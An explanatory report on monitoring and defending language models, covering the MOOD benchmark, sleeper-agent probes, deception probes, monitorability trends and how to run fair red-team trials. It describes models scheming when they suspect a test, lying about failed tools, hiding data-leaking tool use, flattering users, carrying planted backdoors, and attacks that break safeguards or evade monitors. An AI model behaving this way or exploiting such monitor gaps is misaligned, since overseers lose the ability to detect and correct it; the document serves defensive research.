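Commercial classifiers are hard to test on unforeseen failures because their developers have already trained them on a vast range of known ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution, where "out of distribution" means unlike the training data.

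The researchers trained the monitors on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, along with general instruction-following examples, and tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of this data. A language model checked samples of the training data for each kind of failure. It usually flagged less than 1% of the samples, and most of those flags were mistakes.

In four of the test sets, the prompts themselves are unfamiliar:

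- **Jailbreaks:** the model complies with a disguised harmful request.
- **False reports about tools:** the model pretends that a missing tool exists, or says that a failed operation succeeded.
- **Hidden tool use:** the model does something the user doesn't know about, such as sending private data to a third party, and conceals it.
- **Insecure code:** the model answers a programming question with code that contains security flaws.

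In the other three, the prompts are familiar but the answers are not:

- **Scheming:** the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, and it changes its behaviour to serve a harmful long-term plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the model reinforces the user's beliefs instead of telling the truth.
- **Controlling behaviour:** the model tries to direct what the user does.

The basic monitor was a guard model, a type of text classifier. Feng and colleagues combined it with detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is, whether or not it looks harmful. One detector used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They trained a language model on the safe conversations, so high perplexity meant that a new conversation was unlike the safe ones.

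The other detector uses activations. It records the average activation vector μ for safe conversations and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations normally vary. For a new conversation with activations *h*, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

This distance takes normal variation into account. Suppose one number in the vector typically varies by 10 and another, independently, by 1. A departure of 5 from the average then counts as a distance of 0.5 for the first number and 5 for the second.

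The combined score was the classifier's score plus λ times the detector's score. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar harm, and set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of harmful conversations that each monitor caught, using Google's Gemma 2 9B. Unlike the published average, the last row leaves out the familiar conversations.

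| | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
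| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Published average** | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| **Average of the seven unforeseen failures** | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The classifier caught nine-tenths of familiar harm but less than a third of unforeseen harm. On false reports and insecure code, it did worse than a monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random. For example, it missed cases in which a tool failed and the model lied about it, apparently because it had learned that using a tool is safe. In its training data, tools always worked and the conversations about them were safe.

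The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and scheming and barely helped with the three hardest sets. Perplexity, like probes that average over every token, is weak at detecting behaviour that shows up in only a few tokens. Perplexity worked better on sycophancy, where flattering language runs through the whole answer.

### False alarms on harmless novelty

A detector of unusual conversations also flags harmless ones. Feng and colleagues measured this by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, the version with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the 98.4% fell to 7.6%, while the published average detection rate stayed at 44.8%.

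The 1% false positive rate therefore applies only to familiar traffic. If 5% of a service's harmless conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 5.9% of all harmless traffic before the repair and 1.3% after it. A classifier set to flag 5.9% of harmless traffic would also catch more harm, so the detectors' advantage could shrink in a comparison at equal false positive rates. The repair is easy once a developer has noticed the problem, but they would have to repeat it for each new kind of harmless traffic.

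In the Qwen2.5 family, every type of classifier and combination caught more unforeseen harm when built on a larger model. The best combination using the 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a classifier about 20 times larger used without a detector.

More varied training data helped less reliably. The researchers trained one classifier on six of the seven unforeseen failures and tested it on the remaining one. They compared it with a group of classifiers that had each been trained on only one extra failure, and counted a case as caught if any of the group flagged it. If variety helped a classifier learn a general idea of harm, the single classifier should have done much better than the group. It did on some sets, including hidden tool use and scheming, but the results were similar on most.

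MOOD's results can't be used to rank the three defences. Feng and colleagues consider it far harder to fix a model than to monitor one, but they did not test adversarial training. Their activation detector also reads the classifier's activations rather than those of the model that produced the answer, so it could not detect any sign of a hidden intention in that model's activations.

### A planted behaviour that survived training

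Researchers can get around the lack of examples by planting a harmful behaviour themselves. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then pursue a harmful aim. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they seemed safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

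Adversarial training can leave harmful behaviour in place if the search for bad inputs never finds the trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves on its trigger and on several similar phrases. Training on the similar phrases can stop the misbehaviour on those phrases but not on the trigger. The developer then sees the failure rate fall to zero, and testing the similar phrases no longer reveals the problem.

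A much simpler method, linear probes, then worked on the same models. Anthropic built the probes from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the probes predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with AUROC scores above 0.99. They worked across several base models and triggers.

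In these experiments, activations revealed a behaviour that adversarial training had failed to remove. There are reasons to doubt that natural misbehaviour leaves equally clear traces, but if it did, this result would be a strong argument for using model internals.

Training a planted behaviour repeats the same link between one trigger and one response many times, so the model may come to represent "trigger present" as a strong, separate feature that even a crude probe can find. A natural tendency, by contrast, can develop from many different rewards and become mixed in with ordinary work. Anthropic's finding of motivated reasoning suggests that a model can also convince itself that an action is allowed, in which case it may not represent the action as dangerous at all. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that probes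 may have caught the sleeper agents because those models were too simple.

Other good results on planted behaviour need the same caution. In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) fitted four detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance, to the normal internal activity of two Llama models. Together, the detectors were 96% accurate at identifying harmful answers set off by planted triggers. In MOOD, Mahalanobis distance helped the classifier catch only 1.8% of insecure code. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of this gap, but it is what one would expect if planted triggers were unusually easy to detect.

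Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a full audit instead of a single detector. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. But the three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and the paper limits its conclusion to models that sabotage openly.

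### Lying on instruction and lying unprompted

Many kinds of misbehaviour involve deception, so a reliable lie detector could catch some failures that nobody foresaw. Researchers can easily collect lies by telling a model to lie. Probes trained on these lies often score very well, but they may be detecting the instruction to lie, or some other feature of the test, instead of the lie.

*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to 12 questions in one subject, such as geography, and then tested it on answers in another, such as history. The probe scored a perfect 1.0 for every pair of subjects. The paper warns that the probe may have learned the template shared by the lying prompts. The test could not rule this out, because it changed the subject but kept the template.

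Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also found that probes with AUROC scores above 0.96 on clean tests became very unreliable when the inputs changed. In models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, training the probes on texts in varied styles raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983. Narrow training data therefore explains much of this weakness, although a new writing style is a smaller change than a new reason for the model to lie.

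In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested that larger change on Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to lie. Others described a situation in which lying would be useful but left the choice to the model, and a second language model judged whether it had lied. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 50%.

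| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on unprompted lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 100% | 89.3% |
| Unprompted lies | 98.0% | 93.4% |

The probe trained on unprompted lies worked nearly as well on instructed ones, but the probe trained on instructed lies transferred less well to unprompted ones. Luikham suggests that unprompted lies may leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns to detect them can also detect obvious ones. Alternatively, the judge's less consistent labels may have kept the probe from relying on accidental features of the prompts.

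The gap was much larger when probes had to distinguish honest answers from those that invented a falsehood and those that left out something important. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly labelled 99.5% of honest answers, but only 16.4% of unprompted inventions and 39.3% of unprompted omissions. In the unprompted cases, Luikham also found almost no usable signal at the end of the prompt, where a probe trained on such cases scored 53%. This kind of monitor would therefore work only after the model had begun its answer.

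These results come from one model, and the "unprompted" lies still came from scenarios that gave the model a motive. The results suggest that a developer should train a deception probe on lies that nobody asked for, which are harder to collect, especially from a model that behaves differently in tests.

### Using one signal for training and detection

A developer who has a good deception probe may want to use it in training as well, by rewarding the model for low scores. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the score can fall even if the model's behaviour doesn't improve.

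Training a model on a signal may make that signal useless for detection. If a developer trains a model on a probe's score and then uses the same probe as a monitor, a low score could mean that the model is honest or that the probe no longer works. The same problem applies to text classifiers and written reasoning. Because the three defences depend on the same signal, a developer can't work out their combined benefit by testing each one separately.

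The conflict is easier to manage for jailbreaks, because the developer can collect new harmful requests, whose correct labels are known, and check whether the monitor still detects them. With a hidden tendency, there may be no labelled cases to check, so the developer may not notice that the monitor has stopped working.

Developers can also use the signal without directly rewarding the model for avoiding flags. OpenAI, for example, tracks flags for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them to start investigations and to decide whether to continue or change the training. This should put less pressure on the model to learn to evade detection, but choosing between models on the basis of flags still makes the flags somewhat less informative.

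Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models and 100 of them have a hidden harmful tendency. A monitor flags 90 of the harmful models and none of the others, and the developer discards every flagged model. Of the 910 that remain, ten are harmful, so the share of harmful models has fallen from 10% to about 1.1%. That is a large benefit, but the same monitor can't help find the last ten, because it already failed to flag them. A second monitor, kept out of training and selection, might find some of them if it makes different mistakes.

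In an interview with Wiblin, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says it is remarkably convenient for monitoring that models reason in readable English. But Nanda also calls this "very fragile" and warns developers not to do things that would stop it from working.

### Monitoring in December 2026

UK AISI has been measuring how easily monitors could catch new models misbehaving. The monitors are commonly language models that read another model's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties these monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

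Anthropic's interpretability team has the same worry about written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's reasoning stays in its activations, text monitors will have less to read, and developers will have a stronger reason to inspect the activations.

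One of Anthropic's newer tools for this translates activations into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to preserve information about the vector. Unlike a probe, the tool needs no labelled examples of the behaviour, which is an advantage when nobody has foreseen the failure.

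Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. Independent confirmation matters because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a plausible description could still be wrong.

Anthropic now uses activation-reading tools in its production monitors. But Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so developers can't just replace text monitors with them as text monitors become less informative.

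## What early results can and cannot decide

Few developers have time to perfect all three defences. Suppose a team has run small trials of adversarial training, a text classifier and a probe, and must decide how to spend the next 12 weeks. Putting all that time into the option that did best is risky, because its result may be due to luck or an easy test, but more testing leaves less time to build.

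More testing is worthwhile if it improves the team's choice of defence enough to make up for the lost building time. Suppose the team has 12 weeks left and is 70% sure that the text classifier is the right choice, and that work on the wrong defence is worth nothing. Starting now gives an expected 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 useful weeks. Two more weeks of tests would increase this to 0.9 × 10 = 9 weeks if they raised the team's chance of choosing correctly to 90%, but reduce it to 0.8 × 10 = 8 weeks if they raised the chance only to 80%. In practice, work on the second-best defence is rarely wasted, which is a reason to start sooner.

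### What circumstances settle first

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce a monitor, and an attacker can often train away the safeguards in the weights. Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such training. Rando and colleagues explain that this is harder than resisting jailbreaks because the attacker can change the model as well as the prompt. Attackers who did both have broken many of the proposed safeguards. These safeguards are also harder to test, because a search over weights often has a thousand times as many dimensions as a search over inputs.

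Removing the dangerous knowledge from a model would be a stronger safeguard, since no jailbreak could then retrieve it. But a model that fails to give an answer may still contain the information, and Anthropic describes seemingly deleted information as relatively easy to extract. A trial for an open model should therefore include an attacker who retrains it, and should report how much the attacker spent to undo the safeguard. If that is a few hundred dollars, the choice of training method matters much less than the decision to release the weights.

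Access to the model also limits the options. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't attach a probe to it. The company may still be able to retrain the model, because some providers sell fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for the GPT-3.5 models in the bomb-making study.

Delay is mostly a problem with text classifiers. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built processes the answer in batches while the model writes it, and reuses stored computation to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation each time. The user still waits if the service holds back each batch until the classifier approves it. A voice assistant that can tolerate only a tenth of a second of delay might run a probe on every token and a text classifier only on the exchanges the probe flags.

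Checking these constraints takes an afternoon, and it can save a team from testing a defence that it could never deploy.

### What a trial has to hold fixed

For the options that remain, a fair trial fixes the harm, the false positive rate, the compute and the attacker's effort.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate the same quantity. Many published comparisons fail this test because of their choice of requests alone. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, the adult content category included a question about how to use dating apps. Complying with only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. A defence that sensibly lets a model answer such questions scores worse than one that makes it refuse.

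The false positive rate should count harmless requests refused by either the model or its monitors. A retrained model has no threshold to adjust, so it is easiest to measure its refusal rate first and then set the monitors' thresholds to match. The harmless requests should include some close to the dangerous subject, where Anthropic's probe raised more false alarms than its text classifiers.

Compute is harder to equalise because training uses it once and a monitor uses it on every request. Suppose retraining takes as much compute as answering ten million requests, and a monitor adds 1% to each request. The monitor then uses less compute in total until the model has answered a billion requests. Staff time counts as well. Cunningham and colleagues could train many versions of a probe at once by computing the activations during training instead of storing them. That makes it easy to try many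 probes, but the best of 50 will look better than it is until the team tests it on new attacks.

Unequal attacker effort can produce different success rates for equally effective attacks. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one attack used the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the other got a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They also sent Llama 2 7B plain requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, on a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the requests, their judge rated at least one answer harmful. The best jailbreak in a published comparison had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

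A single success rate also hides how a defence holds up as the attacker keeps trying. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows a method from medical statistics that shows this. For each number of strategies *s*, it estimates the share of harmful tasks that no strategy has yet obtained:

$$\text{share unbroken after } s = \prod_{j=1}^{s}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here *nⱼ* is the number of tasks still unbroken before the attacker tries strategy *j*, and *dⱼ* is the number it breaks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a text classifier has 95 unbroken after one strategy but only 20 after ten, while a retrained model has 80 after one and 60 after ten. The classifier protects more tasks if the attacker stops after one strategy, but fewer if the attacker tries all ten. The team therefore has to decide how persistent its real attackers are before it can say which defence is better.

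The judge that grades the answers can favour one defence as well. If the judge recognises a share *t* of truly harmful answers and wrongly condemns a share *f* of harmless ones, then

$$\text{measured rate} = t \times \text{true rate} + f \times (1-\text{true rate})$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. When harm is rare, false positives can outnumber true ones. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, a judge that flags 90% of successes (*t*) and 2% of failures (*f*) gives a measured rate of about 2.9%. These errors can distort comparisons between defences, because a stopped attack looks different under each one. A monitor replaces the answer with a fixed message, whereas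 a model trained with circuit breakers may produce garbled text that confuses a judge. The team should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand for each defence.

### How much a few breaks can show

Even a very large test may leave the ranking open. Anthropic's testers broke the older pair of classifiers 13 times in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier twice in 226,000, so the measured rate fell by more than half. Suppose that the two systems were in fact equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so each of the 15 breaks had a 24.5% chance of landing on it. The probability that it would get two or fewer is

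$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx 0.25$$

Luck alone would therefore produce a result this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. For the final system, which had one break in 198,000 queries against the same 13 in 695,000, the figure is about 15%.

Neither figure is the probability that the systems are equally robust. The results mildly favour the newer systems. A 95% interval for the exchange classifier's rate runs from about 0.05 to about 2 times the older pair's rate. A developer would need roughly 54 breaks in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate. At the older pair's rate, that would take nearly two million queries on each system.

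These calculations wrongly assume that every query is an independent attempt. A tester learns from each refusal, and someone who finds one break can often turn it into another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If the 13 breaks came from six separate discoveries and the two came from one, the 25% would rise to about 46%. The query totals also depend partly on how strict each classifier was, because Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for other purposes.

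A test that finds no breaks only puts an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. No breaks in 1,000 attempts is therefore compatible with a success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

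Similar prompts always make a clean result even less informative. To approximate this effect, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 1,000 prompts in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The test is then equivalent to about 526 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises to roughly 0.57%.

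A team with a few hundred attacks can identify a bad option but can't rank two good ones. Kaur calculates that a team needs 3,679 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful-answer rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives only a 22.6% chance of detecting that fall. By the same method, about 60 prompts per system are enough to detect a fall from 20% to 5%.

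The choice of attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. If it fails against a defence, the odds that the defence is strong improve ninefold. If another campaign breaks 90% of weak defences and 85% of strong ones, its failure improves those odds by a factor of only 1.5, and its success is almost no evidence of weakness. This is why the attacks that beat all 12 published defences did not show which one was best. A team can find out how well its attackers distinguish weak defences from strong ones by having them attack a system that it knows to be weak.

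### Choosing the best addition

Most developers already have some defence, so they need to know what a new one would add. Suppose two defences each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. If the second defence misses half of the attacks that get past the first, 10% × 50% = 5% get past both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers with miss rates *p₁* and *p₂* whose misses have correlation ρ:

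$$\text{both miss} = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When both miss rates are 10%, the probability that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.44 gives the 5% in the example.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested monitors on 560 actions that they should stop an AI agent from taking, such as deleting a production database. Two language models acting as monitors each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, almost five times the share expected if their misses were independent. A set of 174 simple text-matching rules missed more on its own, 13.4%, but pairing it with one of the language models left only 1.3% of the actions uncaught, compared with 5.2% for the two language models together.

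Improving one layer's score may not improve the combination either. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud computing that cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the extra rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three language models. Yang did not test an adaptive attacker, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. On one set of unfamiliar actions, the rules missed 52.9% even though no one was trying to evade them.

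Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven defences around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. When they repeated the same attack on the undefended model, the results of any two runs had a correlation of 0.62 on average, largely because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of defences had a correlation clearly above that level. A team that finds a correlation of 0.6 between two defences should repeat the attack on the undefended model before attributing the correlation to the defences.

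The best defence tested was a text classifier with 8 billion parameters, which cut attack success from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attack succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Where the tests were precise enough to tell, the full combination of defences let through more attacks than the separate results predicted. It also refused 83% of harmless requests instead of the predicted 60%. These refusal rates are far too high for any real product, and the model is old, but a team running a trial still has to attack the assembled system, because it can't calculate the result from tests of each layer.

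### Follow the winner, keep a portfolio or fix the tests

One policy is to put all the work into the method with the best early results. This works when the gap is large or when compute is the deciding factor, as it was for Anthropic's probe cascade. It also avoids splitting the work over three projects, each of which would need its own data, tests and maintenance.

The policy works poorly when the trial differs from later use. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to match its own outputs stopped far more jailbreaks than training it to match its activations. A team that dropped the activation method after that trial would have missed its much better results on reasoning models a few months later. A trial with fixed attacks would also have favoured Google's fine-tuned Gemini, which did badly against adaptive attacks.

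Reversals of early results are the main argument for developing several defences at once. Anthropic's research recommendations list text monitors, activation monitors, detectors of unusual behaviour and defences that adapt to attackers, without choosing among them. They also describe activation monitoring as needing more research before it is reliable enough for production. Cunningham and colleagues later made an activation probe the first stage of a production system. A developer that had abandoned probes because they weren't ready would have had to start again.

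But developers can keep several options available without putting equal effort into each. Maintaining a probe may take only a saved set of labelled conversations and a day of retraining for each new model. Deploying every option at once, however, increases false refusals. Three layers that each wrongly refuse 0.1% of requests can together wrongly refuse up to 0.3%. Rando and colleagues add that complex, secret combinations of safeguards are hard for outsiders to test rigorously, so weaknesses may stay hidden.

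Two position papers from February 2025 suggest that researchers should work on the tests first. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet measure progress on language models because harm has no formal definition, attackers face no clear limits, and companies change their models without notice. They want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real security problem or advance scientific understanding, and they recommend small, well-defined problems for the latter.

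Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, propose specific problems that are simpler and more measurable. For example, a test might measure only whether an attacker can make a model reveal a hidden key or use slurs, which a program can detect. They also call for open models, shared leaderboards and well-documented attacks, so that results from different groups can be compared.

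The 2026 experiment with three secrets hidden in a chatbot's instructions supports part of this case. It was close to the hidden-key test and showed clear differences between the defences. But its scoring counted only exact copies of the secrets, which left a gap between the simple test and the real threat. Schwinn and colleagues list such a gap as an objection to their own proposal, and they mention a similar problem with jailbreaks. People discovered that putting a request in the past tense defeated most leading models, which the automated tests of the time had not revealed.

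Later results have weakened other parts of the case. Schwinn and colleagues thought outside researchers were unlikely to break large numbers of language-model defences, as they had with image classifiers, because this would take too much time and computing power. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 such defences. Their team included researchers from the largest AI companies, so the point about resources may still hold for most universities. Both papers also relied on people finding better attacks than programs did. By September 2026, Anthropic's automated system was beating the best human results in almost every comparison, which makes strong, repeatable tests much easier to run.

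The position papers are mainly about research whose results many groups need to compare. A developer choosing for its own product has an easier problem, since it can freeze the model version, write its own definition of harm and log every attempt. It has to choose before the field agrees on a benchmark, but it can spend a week or two making its own trial fair. The tests only need to distinguish between the options it is considering.

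### A staged decision rule

The team can use all three policies if it applies them at different times. The schedule below covers 12 weeks, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. **Check the constraints (week 1).** Remove every option that the release plan, the access to the model or the permitted delay rules out. Write down the harm, the highest acceptable refusal rate and the compute budget. Build the test set, and keep part of it unseen until the end.
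2. **Screen the options (weeks 2–3).** Give each option the same tuning time and about 200 varied attacks at the same refusal rate. If the attacks aren't too similar, this is enough to tell a success rate of 5% from one of 15%. Drop an option only if it does at least three times as badly as the leader and also catches little of what the leader misses.
3. **Attack what remains (weeks 4–5).** Have several people or automated systems start separate campaigns, with equal effort against each option and each promising combination. Include the undefended model and a defence known to be weak.
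4. **Build (weeks 6–11).** Put most of the time into the combination that lets the fewest attacks through within the limits. If two are too close to separate, take the one that needs less compute or is easier to repair. Spend about a tenth of the time keeping the other options usable.
5. **Retest (week 12).** Attack the assembled system with the unseen requests and at least one new kind of attack, then measure refusals on live traffic before the system starts to block anything.

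The evidence the team should demand before dropping an option depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Kaur derives a rule of this kind for deploying a model, and the same reasoning works here. If wrongly dropping a defence would do ten times as much damage as keeping it for another quarter, the team should drop it only when the odds are at least ten to one that it isn't worth keeping. A weak result in a small trial rarely justifies dropping a defence, but a constraint such as having no access to activations does so immediately.

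The conditions for dropping and reviving an option differ between the defences:

| | Drop it if | Revive it if |
|---|---|---|
| **Robustness training** | It exceeds the refusal limit at every setting tried, or an attacker can cheaply remove it from a model with public weights | The developer is about to train a new model anyway, plans to release weights, or finds attacks that every monitor misses |
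| **Text classifier** | It is too slow or uses too much compute even as the second stage of a cascade | A smaller model reaches the same accuracy, or attackers learn to evade the probe |
| **Probe** | The developer can't read the activations, or the probe misses the same attacks as the text classifier and saves no compute | The developer gains access, collects examples of a new harm, or finds that the model's written reasoning has become less informative |

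The team should apply the rule separately to jailbreaks, prompt injections and harm that no attacker asked for, because a defence that works best against one may fail against another. Screening is least reliable for the last of these, since the team may have few real examples and the model may recognise that it is being tested. It therefore makes sense to keep more defences under consideration for longer there, and to keep at least one monitor out of both training and model selection so that its warnings remain useful evidence.
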